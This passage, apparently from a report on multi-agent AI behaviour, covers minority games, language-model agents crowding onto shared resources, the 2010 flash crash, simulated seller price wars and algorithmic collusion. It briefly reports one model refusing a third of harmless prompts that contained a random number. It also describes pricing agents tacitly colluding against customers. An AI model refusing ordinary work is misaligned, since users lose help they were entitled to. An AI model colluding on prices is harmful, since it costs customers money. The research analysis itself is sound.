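Later work reviewed in *Minority Games* (Yeung and Zhang, 2008) found that the outcome depends on the number of possible histories divided by the number of players, 2^M/N. If players have two tables each, the splits are most even when this ratio is about 0.34, and much more even than coin tosses would produce. As the ratio falls below that, there are too few different tables for the number of players, so more players make the same choices. When the ratio is small enough, the splits are more lopsided than coin tosses would produce.

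### The share at which the advantage ends

*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) analyses how the advantage of a stronger model changes as more players use it. In its version of the game, winners gain a point each round and losers lose one. After any given history, the weaker agents lean slightly towards one side, and each picks it with probability ½ + e. A stronger agent spots the lean and picks the other side with probability q.

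If e = 0.1 and q = 0.8, a weaker agent picks the favoured side 60% of the time and a stronger agent avoids it 80% of the time. With 10 stronger agents out of 100, the favoured side gets an average of 56 votes, 54 from the weaker agents and two from the stronger ones. That makes it the crowded side, so the stronger agents usually win. With 25 stronger agents, it gets an average of 50 votes, 45 from the weaker agents and five from the stronger ones, and the stronger agents lose their advantage because the sides are even.

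In general, if f is the share of stronger agents, the favoured side's average lead, per agent, is

2e(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f

Here 2e is a weaker agent's average push towards the favoured side (60% minus 40% in the example), and 2q − 1 is a stronger agent's average push away from it (80% minus 20%). The lead is zero when

f* = 2e / (2e + 2q − 1)

With the values above, f* is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. A better model lowers this threshold because fewer agents are then enough to tip the balance. If the stronger model detected the lean every time, f* would be 17%. The threshold also falls if the weaker agents become harder to predict. Halving e to 0.05, with q still at 0.8, lowers it to 14%.

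### Herding or spreading out beyond the threshold

Below the threshold, in a large population, a stronger agent earns an average of 0.6 points a round and a weaker one loses 0.2. Above it, the result depends on whether the stronger agents take one another into account.

If they don't, they all keep avoiding the side that the weaker agents favour, so the other side becomes the crowded one. Chong and colleagues call this herding. The stronger agents' gain of 0.6 turns into a loss of 0.6 once their share passes 25%.

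If they do, just enough of them take the less crowded side to fill it, and the rest lose that round. As a group they then win what the weaker agents lose, so each earns 2e(1 − f)/f on average. This edge is positive but shrinks as their share of the population rises, because more of them split the losses of a smaller group. The formula does not contain q, so once their share has passed the threshold, an even better model would not raise their earnings.

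Agents that cannot communicate could still spread out by chance, if each sometimes ignored its own analysis and tossed a private coin. If stronger agents do this with probability r, their average push falls from 2q − 1 to (1 − r)(2q − 1). To stay on the winning side, they need r to be greater than

r* = 1 − 2e(1 − f) / ((2q − 1)f)

For e = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the formulas give these results:

| Share of stronger agents | Their average points if they herd | Their average points if they spread out | Coin-toss rate they must exceed |
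|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.60 | +0.60 | None needed |
| 40% | −0.60 | +0.30 | 50% |
| 50% | −0.60 | +0.20 | 67% |
| 80% | −0.60 | +0.05 | 92% |

Tossing a coin at a fixed rate only raises the share at which the reversal comes. If stronger agents did so half the time, the reversal would come at a share of 40% instead of 25%, and beyond it they would lose 0.3 points a round instead of 0.6. But they would also earn only 0.3 points a round while they were rare. The best rate depends on how many rivals use the same model, which an agent usually can't see.

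If owners chose models only by their results in such a game, herding would keep adoption close to the threshold. Owners would switch to the stronger model when adoption was below the threshold and drop it when adoption was above. *Memory and limit cycles in rock-scissors-paper* (2015) describes a similar pattern in a simulation where successful players multiply. Players with long memories spread at first. Once they are common, play begins to cycle, and players with short memories do better because their information is more recent. The mix then fluctuates around the point where the cycles start. Owners of AI agents would probably respond more slowly, because they also use the same model for work with no contested steps. Adoption could therefore go well past the threshold.

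The advantage of a better model does not always reverse when rivals have it too. *Enhanced winnings in a mixed-ability population playing a minority game* (Johnson, Hui and colleagues, 1999) simulated 101 players with memories of either three or six rounds. Players with the longer memory won more than half of their rounds until they made up about 55% of the population. Above that share their edge faded, but even a lone short-memory player did no better than they did. Each player had its own seven randomly drawn tables, which may have kept the long-memory players from acting as a bloc. The population as a whole won most often with about 65 long-memory players and 35 short-memory ones.

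### A pilot with eleven language-model agents

Chong and colleagues tested their predictions on 11 agents, each running either Gemini 3.1 Pro or the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The agents saw which side had won the last three rounds. Each game lasted 100 rounds, and the researchers analysed the last 50. They estimated e at 0.039 and q at 0.737 from games with either no Pro agents or one. These estimates give a threshold share of 0.14.

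The next table compares the Pro agents' measured advantage, in points per round over the Flash-Lite agents, with what three kinds of behaviour would produce in a group of 11:

| Pro agents | Share | Measured | Herding | Shared rule that ignores the crowd | Spreading out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 18% | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.05 | +0.23 |
| 3 | 27% | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.11 | +0.21 |
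| 6 | 55% | −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.28 | +0.36 |

The estimated threshold was 0.13, very close to the prediction, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The prediction has a 95% range of 0.07 to 0.25, and the estimate comes from drawing a line between the results for one Pro agent and two. The lone Pro agent's measured advantage was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.13, so it may have had no real advantage.

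The reversal at a share of 0.55 is clearer, although it rests on two games. When all 11 agents ran Pro, they lost an average of 0.40 points a round, compared with 0.26 when they all ran Flash-Lite. Eleven agents tossing coins would lose about 0.25, because more of them lose than win in every round. Flash-Lite, the weaker model, did about as well as chance, and Pro did worse.

The crowd-ignoring rule in the table, a calculated control, weakens the explanation. Six agents out of 11 are a majority, so if they choose alike they lose whichever side they pick, even if they have noticed nothing about the weaker agents. Pro's choices went against the crowd's lean 54% of the time, about midway between the 50% that the crowd-ignoring rule would give and the 60% expected from herding. The pilot is therefore decent evidence that agents lose by acting alike, but poor evidence that Pro was exploiting its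 weaker rivals in the first place.

Running the same model did not by itself make agents act alike. In the mixed games, the correlation between agents' choices was 0.22 to 0.25 among Pro agents and close to zero among Flash-Lite agents. This fits Ross and colleagues' finding that more capable models act more alike, though comparing only two models cannot confirm it.

Chong and colleagues also ran a second set of games with private randomness, in which every agent received its own random number each round and could use or ignore it. The correlation among Pro agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 in pairs and from 0.25 to 0.09 in groups of six, but hardly changed in groups of three. The Pro agents did not regain their advantage. Six Pro agents still trailed by 0.24 in the only game played, and the lone Pro agent lost its edge.

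This treatment did not really test coin-tossing, because Pro seems to have followed the number in only about a sixth of its choices. Randomness worked better in an older simulation that built it into the players. In *Enhanced Winning in a Competing Population by Random Participation*, Yip, Lo and colleagues found that minority-game players who participated only at random kept an advantage even when they made up 60% of a crowded population.

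### When capacity decides whether sophistication helps

In the minority game, just under half of the players can win. Real resources have other limits, such as two charging points for seven electric cars. Johnson, the physicist who led the 1999 simulation, varied the limit in a follow-up, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026). Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to request a resource that could serve between one and six of them. If too many requested it, the system overloaded and the agents that had held back won the round.

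Johnson compared five populations. In the simplest, agents tossed a weighted coin. In the other four, they used small language models, of 124 to 410 million parameters, to predict demand from past figures. One of these had identical models that adjusted their behaviour by trial and error, another had a variety of models that did not adjust, and a third had both variety and adjustment. The fourth added a mechanism that sorted agents into groups with similar habits. Johnson calculated the results for the two populations without variety and simulated the other three, with 20 runs of 500 rounds at each capacity.

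Which population did best depended on the ratio of capacity to the number of agents. When the resource could serve less than about half of the agents, the coin-tossers overloaded it least often and the identical models that adjusted overloaded it most often. When it could serve more than about 60%, the two most sophisticated populations almost never overloaded it. The crossover was also close to one half with 11 and 15 agents. In the 15-agent version, grouping cut the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 40% of the number of agents but raised it by 8.9 points when capacity was 67%.

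The coin-tossers had an advantage because their designer used the resource's capacity to set their request rate, while the language models did not know the capacity. Each coin-tosser requested the resource with probability C/N, where C is the capacity and N is the number of agents, so their average total demand equaled the capacity. The experiment therefore shows that random requests at the right rate can beat these models when a resource is scarce, not that a weaker model can beat a stronger one.

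The crossover at one half may also have a simple cause. In the population with groups, only about three or four of the seven agents asked for the resource, even when it could serve more. That many requests overload a resource that can serve two and leave places empty at one that can serve six, but overload rates do not measure empty places.

When the resource could serve only one agent, certain agents in the grouped population won 84% of rounds even though the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. An agent can win an overloaded round only by holding back, so most of those wins came in rounds when the agent did not use the resource.

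Johnson cites an earlier study, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), as evidence that much larger models have the same problem. In that study, four agents competed for a resource that could serve two. Larger models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, compared with about 31% for coin tosses. However, the study's 43 runs also varied in group size, capacity, personality instructions and added randomness, and Mori and Johnson warn that such differences may explain part of the gap.

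The personality instructions alone had a much larger effect. In games with three larger-model agents and room for one, the overload rate was 25% when all the agents were instructed to be cautious and 89% when all were instructed to be optimistic. That 64-point difference is more than three times the gap between larger and smaller models, so the study cannot show that model size caused that gap.

### Correct evidence that still leaves capacity unused

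Agents can also crowd together because they have all learned something true. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. The larger server had failed and recovered, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as down. In the main test, nine agents had one last chance to finish their jobs. The recovered server could process six jobs and the other two, so eight of the nine agents could finish.

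The researchers showed every agent a record of a job that had just succeeded on the recovered server. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 then sent nearly all their requests there, so about six jobs finished while the other server was almost idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server instead and finished 4.9 jobs on average.

If eight of the nine agents choose the recovered server, the ninth has a six-in-nine chance of finishing its job there but would be certain to finish it on the smaller server. If each agent had independently chosen the recovered server with probability of about 0.74, the group would have finished 7.4 jobs on average.

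The evidence helped Sol's groups, which finished 6.0 jobs with it and 2.1 without it. But the nine agents received identical prompts, so they were all equally likely to pick the recovered server, and for most models that likelihood was close to 100%. Telling Luna and Haiku how many agents were competing did not spread them out overall.

More information about other agents can make crowding worse. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, ran six games with ten copies of one small model, Qwen2.5 7B. In their version of El Farol, the group tended to do worse as its agents saw more of one another's past choices. This information helped or made no difference in games that rewarded agreement or shared discoveries.

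Ezaki and colleagues had more success with private random numbers than Chong and colleagues did. Ezaki's team gave each agent a number without saying what to do with it. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each received a different one. Across all the groups, both conditions used the same set of prompts, so only how the numbers were distributed could make a difference.

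Sol's groups finished an average of 7.25 jobs when their agents had different numbers, 6.00 with no number, and 5.12 with a common number. Gemini's groups averaged 7.25, 5.04, and 5.50, respectively. Both models chose the recovered server about as often with different numbers as with a common one, but agents in the same group were less likely to crowd onto one server when their numbers differed. But Haiku ignored the numbers, and Luna nearly did. In a related test, Opus refused to answer a third of the prompts that contained a number.

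Giving agents a rule for using the numbers also had mixed results. One rule sent agents with a number below 0.22 to the smaller server and let the others choose. It raised Haiku's average from 6.00 to 7.33 jobs but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because many agents that were free to choose also went to the smaller server. When the rule assigned every agent to a server, Sol and Haiku followed it exactly and finished about 7.5 jobs. To finish eight every time, the agents would need a coordinator that assigns jobs to servers, or another chance to react.

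Agents acting alike did no damage when the system had spare capacity. With six jobs left instead of nine, or two rounds instead of one, they could all choose the recovered server and still finish every job. An owner therefore needs to compare the agents' combined demand with what the system can handle before the deadline.

### What small populations can show about large ones

The language-model experiments in this section had three to 16 agents. Groups of this size are enough to show that copies of a model can crowd together and do worse as a result, but they are less useful for predicting the size of the losses among hundreds or thousands of agents.

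The threshold should change little with group size. For e = 0.1 and q = 0.8, Chong and colleagues calculated that herding agents would lose their advantage at a share of 0.30 in a group of 11 and 0.26 in a group of 101, compared with 0.25 in an unlimited population. But the fall is gradual in a small group and almost sudden in a large one, so an owner who extrapolated from a small test might wrongly expect a warning period.

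Small groups also understate how much worse it is for agents to act alike than to act independently. When all 11 agents in the pilot ran Pro, the average correlation between their choices was 0.16. By the same arithmetic as for shared errors, the proportion choosing one side would typically differ from one half by about 24 percentage points, about 1.6 times the 15 points expected from coin tosses. With 1,001 agents and the same correlation, the difference would still be about 20 points, nearly 13 times the 1.6 points expected from coin tosses.

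The minority-game research gives another reason to expect more crowding in large groups. With a memory of three rounds there are eight possible histories, so simple players with two tables each start to crowd at about 24 players, and the splits get worse as more join. The 11-agent pilot was well below that size. Language models do not choose from two fixed tables, so that threshold may not apply to them, but the research shows that a group can behave well at one size and badly at another even when its members stay the same.

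Other features of these experiments probably exaggerate the problem. Most of them used copies of one or two models with almost identical prompts. Agents that work for different owners have different instructions, tools and past results, which could lead them to choose differently, much as private numbers did for Sol. They could also learn over thousands of rounds to avoid crowded options, whereas Ezaki and colleagues' agents had only one last decision. A large population of agents with varied inputs might therefore crowd less than 11 near-copies, even if most run the same model.

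## Flash crashes and price collapses among AI sellers

Agents can also harm one another without making the same choices. On 6 May 2010, trading programs with quite different jobs drove American share prices down by several percent within minutes, with no news to explain the fall. Most prices recovered within half an hour. Agent Bazaar, which simulates a marketplace run by language models, compares its sellers' bankruptcies to that flash crash.

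### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The staffs of America's two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), released the official account in September 2010 as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 that trades only on the CME, a Chicago exchange. Prices had been falling all day because of worries about Greek government debt, and there were fewer standing offers to buy than usual.

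At 2:32 p.m. a fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect the shares it held against a further fall. It used a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every E-mini trade that week by account. They classified 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders, which buy and sell all day but keep their positions small. These traders bought some of what the fund sold, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Less active market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. Traders who were probably selling shares in New York at the same time bought most of the excess, and their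 share sales carried the fall into the stock market.

The high-frequency traders also passed contracts back and forth among themselves. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings. By 2:45:28 standing offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the amount that morning. The price had fallen nearly 5% in three and a half minutes.

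The exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds. They do this when stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, would push the price down by more than six index points, or about half a percent. During the pause, traders could send, change or cancel orders but not trade. An auction then set a single price for reopening. The E-mini was back at its earlier level within ten minutes, even though the fund's program was still selling.

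Some shares reached their lowest prices after the futures had begun to recover. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46 p.m., sold for one cent at 2:47:54, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. According to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, the New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some shares, so orders moved to other exchanges with fewer buyers. In all, more than 20,000 trades were made at least 60% above or below the 2:40 prices.

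### How each program's reaction worsened conditions for the others

Each program followed a sensible rule. Selling a fixed share of trading volume is a common way to avoid moving the price, because high volume usually means there are many buyers. A high-frequency trader that reaches its position limit sells to avoid a loss it can't afford. A market maker withdraws its offers when the price falls without explanation, because other traders may have information it lacks.

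The fund's program was designed to sell faster when trading volume rose, but high-frequency traders were raising volume by reselling contracts to one another, without any new buyers. The fund's sales filled the traders' limited capacity to hold contracts, and the traders' own sales lowered the price. The falling price gave others a reason to withdraw from the market.

A simple model shows how strong this feedback could be. Suppose the program sells s contracts in a minute, high-frequency traders resell each of them k times, and other trading amounts to B contracts. In the next minute, the program sells

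0.09 × (B + (1 + k)s)

If B and k stay the same, its sales settle at

s = 0.09B / (1 − 0.09(1 + k))

With B at 25,000 and no reselling, the program sells about 2,500 contracts a minute, close to its actual average of 2,700 before the pause. With five resales per contract it sells about 4,900 a minute, and with eight about 11,800. With more than ten, sales keep growing until the order is complete. Nobody has measured k, the number of resales per contract, so the model shows only that a rule safe at one level of reselling can be dangerous at another.

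Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders' positions moved with prices in the same way during the crash as on the previous three days. Their share of trading fell from 34% to 29%. Just before the trading pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts as the price fell further, but the data don't show how much of that fall they caused. The same trading pattern that had done no visible harm on the previous three days may therefore have contributed to the crash when a much larger order arrived.

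### Why testing each program alone would have missed the danger

If the fund had tested its program on a recording of past trading, the program would have sold 9% of the recorded volume without trouble, because that volume does not rise when the program sells. A high-frequency firm testing its own program would have confirmed that it stayed within its position limit. Both programs would have passed because the danger came from their effect on each other.

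FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* describes a proposal for firms to show that they had tested their algorithms in several highly volatile markets. This is better than testing only in calm conditions, but to find the feedback between programs, a tester also needs working copies of the other programs, some of them already near their limits, and an order too large for them to absorb.

The fund's program had no bug in the usual sense, and it sold all 75,000 contracts as instructed. But Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) show in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* that a crash like this can be extremely costly for a large seller. If the fund intended to sell at reasonable prices, its program was unreliable under those conditions.

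### Disputes over the cause

In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means misleading other traders with orders one intends to cancel. On the day of the crash, he placed about $200 million of E-mini sell orders and changed or replaced them 19,000 times before cancelling them. *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"* (Peterson, 2015) puts his alleged profits from spoofing at $40 million. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea does not establish that he caused the crash.

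Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, checked the prosecutors' explanation against millisecond-level records of every order in the E-mini's published order book. Sell orders far outnumbered buy orders, as the charges implied, but the excess was well away from the current price. On the days they studied, such an excess had almost no relationship with later prices. They concluded that Sarao was very unlikely to have caused the crash and that the fund's sale, in an already unsettled market, was enough to explain it. They could not rule out that some programs had reacted to his orders, because outsiders have no access to those programs.

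The role of the fund's sale is also disputed. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program could not have forced the price down because it only posted offers and waited for buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues cite strong evidence against this argument. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the fund's own trading records, found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

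Another explanation is fragmentation, meaning that trading was spread over too many exchanges. Normally, arbitrage keeps a share's price about the same on every exchange, so a seller on one exchange indirectly reaches buyers on all of them. Menkveld and Yueshen found what they call suggestive evidence that this arbitrage stopped working, leaving the fund dependent on buyers in one market. An INSEAD Knowledge article about their study adds that the first shares to crash were those whose prices had been the first to differ between exchanges. *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* (Madhavan, 2012) also found that fragmentation helped explain the most extreme price moves. Fragmentation is a good explanation for one-cent trades in individual shares, but it explains less about the start of the crash, because the E-mini trades on a single exchange.

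It's also uncertain why prices recovered. The recovery began almost immediately after the five-second pause, which is the main evidence that the pause worked. But Aldrich and colleagues found that published reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund became increasingly late as the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery started straight afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they couldn't trust the prices they saw, and returned once they knew which ones were old. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary. Heavy message traffic alone is a poor explanation for the crash, since 9 August 2011 had even more traffic and no comparable crash.

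The evidence is strongest that the fund's order was too large for the traders to absorb and that buyers disappeared. There is fairly good evidence that the fund's sale triggered the crash, but only weak evidence that spoofing was a major cause. The pause and the relabelled reports came so close together that data from one crash cannot separate their effects.

### Trading pauses and price bands after 2010

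At the time of the crash, trading across the whole American stock market paused only if the Dow Jones index fell by at least 10%. The Dow fell about 9%, so trading continued. The SEC soon worked with the exchanges on pauses for individual shares. From June 2010, trading in a share stopped for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

In 2013 the exchanges began replacing these pauses with price bands, known as Limit Up-Limit Down. Most shares in large companies can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses. The exchanges also lowered the first market-wide threshold to a 7% fall in the S&P 500, so a fall as deep as the one in 2010 would now stop trading for 15 minutes.

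The bands prevent trades like the one-cent sale of Accenture by design, but their wider effects are less clear. On 24 August 2015 they caused nearly 1,300 pauses, many of them in exchange-traded funds. The pauses made it hard for traders to work out what the funds were worth, and some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held. The market-wide pause took effect four times in March 2020, but nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without it. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016 and dropped it within a week, after two days of heavy selling in which traders may have rushed to sell before the rule closed the market.

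Rules designed for earlier programs may also fail to trigger during crashes caused by language-model agents. Wang and Saxena built a simulated market around the decisions of GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run, but the Limit Up-Limit Down trading pause did not start in any of 300 headline runs. The agents sold their whole positions within one decision cycle, so the price may not have stayed at its limit long enough to trigger the pause. Even without false news, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash the size of the 2010 flash crash from 9.2% to 17.3%.

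Wang and Saxena removed both effects with automatic halts, which froze orders without waiting for a language model's decision, and with hard loss limits outside the model. None of the 15 published agent designs they reviewed described such a halt. A loss limit that only blocks further orders cannot add to the selling, but one that sells automatically after a fall can, as investors' stop orders did in some shares in 2010.

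### Five AI firms in one simulated market

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates shopkeepers instead of traders. Five firms run by copies of one language model sell the same product for 365 simulated days. Each firm starts with $500, pays $1 per unit and has overheads of $2 a day. Every day, it sees some of its competitors' previous prices, sets its own price and decides how much stock to buy. On average, 30 customers arrive each day, and each buys from the cheapest of a few randomly chosen firms. A firm that runs out of money leaves the market for good.

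When customers compared three firms, 87% of firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, versus 67% for GPT 5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Gemini firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost, and the surviving firm then charged an average of 3.4 times its cost. The Sonnet firms' prices settled at about 1.9 times cost.

Each setting had three runs of five firms, so these percentages represent 13, 10 and 0 bankruptcies out of 15 firms. The difference between Gemini and Sonnet is large enough to take seriously, but the one between Gemini and GPT could easily be due to chance. All three developers have since released newer models. Because all five firms in each run used the same model, the results don't show whether one Sonnet firm would survive against four Gemini firms.

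Firms in this market had little room for mistakes. The paper's profit formula includes a 5% tax on each firm's cash. If firms pay it daily, as the formula implies, a firm that neither buys nor sells goes bankrupt after about 51 days, compared with 250 days without the tax. Firms with larger reserves might have had time to notice a price war and recover from it.

### Why comparing more sellers made collapse more likely

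Shoppers who compare more prices normally get a better deal, but in this market comparison also decides how many firms have any customers at all. If all five charge different prices, their expected shares of customers follow from the rules:

| Firms each customer compares | Cheapest | Second | Third | Fourth | Most expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
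| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When customers look at only one firm, a price cut doesn't attract more customers. Each firm serves about six a day and can cover its overheads by charging $1.33. When customers compare three firms, the two most expensive firms sell nothing and have to cut their prices, which pushes other firms into the last two places. When customers compare all five, the cheapest firm serves about 30 a day and covers its overheads at $1.07. The other four have no income, so most firms can fail even if none sells below cost.

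Real shops are less exposed to this because their products differ and customers have habits, so each shop keeps some customers when a rival charges a few cents less. Karten and colleagues suggest, however, that the complexity of real markets would probably make the failures worse. The size of the effect in this market is therefore a poor guide to its size in others.

### What price-holding instructions and training achieved

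The researchers next told some firms to act as "stabilizing firms", which had to keep their prices above cost, ignore competitors' price cuts and buy stock cautiously. These firms also reviewed their best past days before each decision.

When customers saw only one firm, three stabilizing firms out of five were enough to keep bankruptcies at 20% or less with every model. When customers compared three firms, Gemini's bankruptcy rate stayed above 80% with three stabilizing firms and fell to 7% only when all five were stabilizing. GPT's rate rose from 67% with no stabilizing firms to more than 80% with three, although a difference of two or three firms may be chance. When customers compared all five, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt with every model, even when all five were stabilizing. This fits the table above, since a firm that holds its price gets no customers if another charges slightly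 less.

Karten and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Training began in markets with five stabilizing firms and reduced that number as more firms survived. Over 27 rounds, the market-wide survival rate rose from 21% to 87%. Survival among the ordinary firms, which had no instructions to hold prices, rose from zero to 68%, so the trained model also helped its competitors.

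This is promising but limited evidence that training can prevent price wars. Each training run lasted only 32 days. If the firms had the same starting cash and tax as in the main experiment, even a firm that did no business would have survived that long. The opponents were also fixed copies of the original model, and Karten and colleagues say they have not tested the trained model against agents that keep adapting. A rival that learned the trained model's steady price of around $2 could charge $1.95 and take many of its customers.

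That price is also about twice the cost, so customers pay for some of the stability, and sellers who keep prices high can be a problem too. The trained model ranked first out of 20 on the researchers' overall score, with 0.79, against 0.60 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.38 for GPT 5.4. But the score's "welfare" component measures how many participants survive, not how much customers pay, so a model can do well on it by keeping sellers in business at its customers' expense.

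### How far the comparison with 2010 holds

Karten and colleagues call the price war a language-model version of the 2010 flash crash. In both, each agent's sensible responses to the others make conditions worse for all of them. If a competitor cuts its price to $1.20, cutting to $1.19 is reasonable, just as selling was for a trader at its position limit.

But the price war lacks the quick recovery that defines a flash crash. In 2010, some investors still had money and thought the shares were worth about as much as before, and prices rose once they returned. Bankrupt firms in Agent Bazaar never return, and prices rise later because the survivor has no competition. Customers also keep buying throughout the price war, whereas in 2010 the buyers disappeared.

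The researchers' other experiment, a used-car market, has a closer parallel to the traders' withdrawal. One dishonest seller controlled several of the 12 seller accounts and advertised poor cars as good ones. As the number of dishonest accounts rose from three to nine, bids from the 12 buyers fell from about ten a round to about six. Like the traders who doubted the prices on their screens, the buyers bid less when they couldn't tell which offers to trust.

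The remedies differ too. A five-second pause may help when willing buyers exist but need time to return. It is less likely to end a price war, because the firms would face the same competitors, costs and customers afterwards. The E-mini's sharpest fall in 2010 was over in less than four minutes, but a price war among shopkeepers takes days or months, so an owner who checks the accounts every week has a chance to stop an agent that sells below cost.

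## Whether learning agents settle on competition or collusion

In Agent Bazaar, the Gemini firms competed until most went bankrupt. Sellers can also compete too little. In tacit collusion, agents keep prices or profits above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. Many economists use "collusion" only when a threat of retaliation keeps prices high. The distinction matters for forecasting because, without that threat, high prices can disappear as soon as one seller tries a lower price.

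### Pricing programs that learned to charge more

Most of the experiments use Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. The program keeps a table with an estimate of the future profit from each action in each situation. After each action, it moves that estimate towards the result it got. Over time it experiments less and chooses the action with the highest estimate more often.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two learning programs sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In each period, each program saw both prices from the previous period and chose its next price from 15 options. Competing firms would have charged about 1.47 and a monopoly about 1.93. In the main experiment, the programs' profits ended up 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The figure was 64% with three firms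 and 56% with four.

The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its own price to about 1.54 in the next period. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the profits of the program that made it in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3–4%. The threat of retaliation could hardly deter programs that gave little weight to future profits, and these programs earned only slightly more than firms do under competition.

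Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, give good reasons to doubt that this response is punishment. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and found the same response to a price cut. But when they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other program cut its own price in 960 of the pairs, although there was nothing to punish. In 914 pairs, the programs returned to the same pattern of prices from every possible starting point. A return to high prices after a price cut is therefore weak evidence of a threat to punish price cuts.

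Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable response to each program's final strategy. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best response raised profits by 17.5% on average. Prices stayed high because the programs had not found that response, not because a threat made it unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues, however, found that both programs were already playing their best responses in about half of sessions. The two studies trained their programs somewhat differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Both found high prices, so that result is well established, but it remains uncertain whether a threat sustains them.

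### Training time and identical algorithms

With settings in the middle of the range that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2026) concludes that Q-learning can reach collusion only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's goals.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms could train their programs in a simulation first. But what a program learns with one partner helps little with another. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs that had trained separately, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The programs were still learning, so they regained most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the same test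 with learning switched off, and 80% of the price increase disappeared.

Faster algorithms weaken the objection that collusion takes too long to learn. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) cites work in which newer algorithms reached high prices after much less training than Q-learning needs.

Den Boer and colleagues also object that the experiments require competitors to use the same algorithm, when a real firm could switch to a better one. In one experiment reviewed in *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a deep-learning program exploited a slower Q-learning program instead of colluding with it. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), there is also little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices. The experiments therefore show that high prices can arise without communication, but not how often this happens in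 real markets.

### Two routes to collusion among traders

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2024) puts Q-learning programs into a simulated market for one asset. In each period, a few informed traders learn what the asset is worth and place orders. Noise traders buy or sell at random, and another group of investors buys more when the price is low, whatever the news. A market maker sets the price, trying to keep its pricing errors and its holdings small.

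In this market, traders collude by trading less than they would if they competed. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) shows why with a simpler version that has two informed traders. Suppose the asset turns out to be worth $1 more than expected. If the traders compete, each orders 0.71 units, and their orders raise the price by 67 cents on average. If they collude, each orders 0.53 units, the price rises by only 50 cents on average, and each earns 12.5% more. The price also reflects less of what the traders know about the asset's value.

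Dou and colleagues found two ways in which the programs learned to limit their trading. The first relies on threats. When there is little noise, a trader can tell from the price that someone else has traded too much. The programs learned to trade cautiously while the price stayed near its expected level and aggressively after a large deviation, which reduced everyone's profits. This worked only if informed orders also had a small effect on the price, because otherwise there was too little profit to protect.

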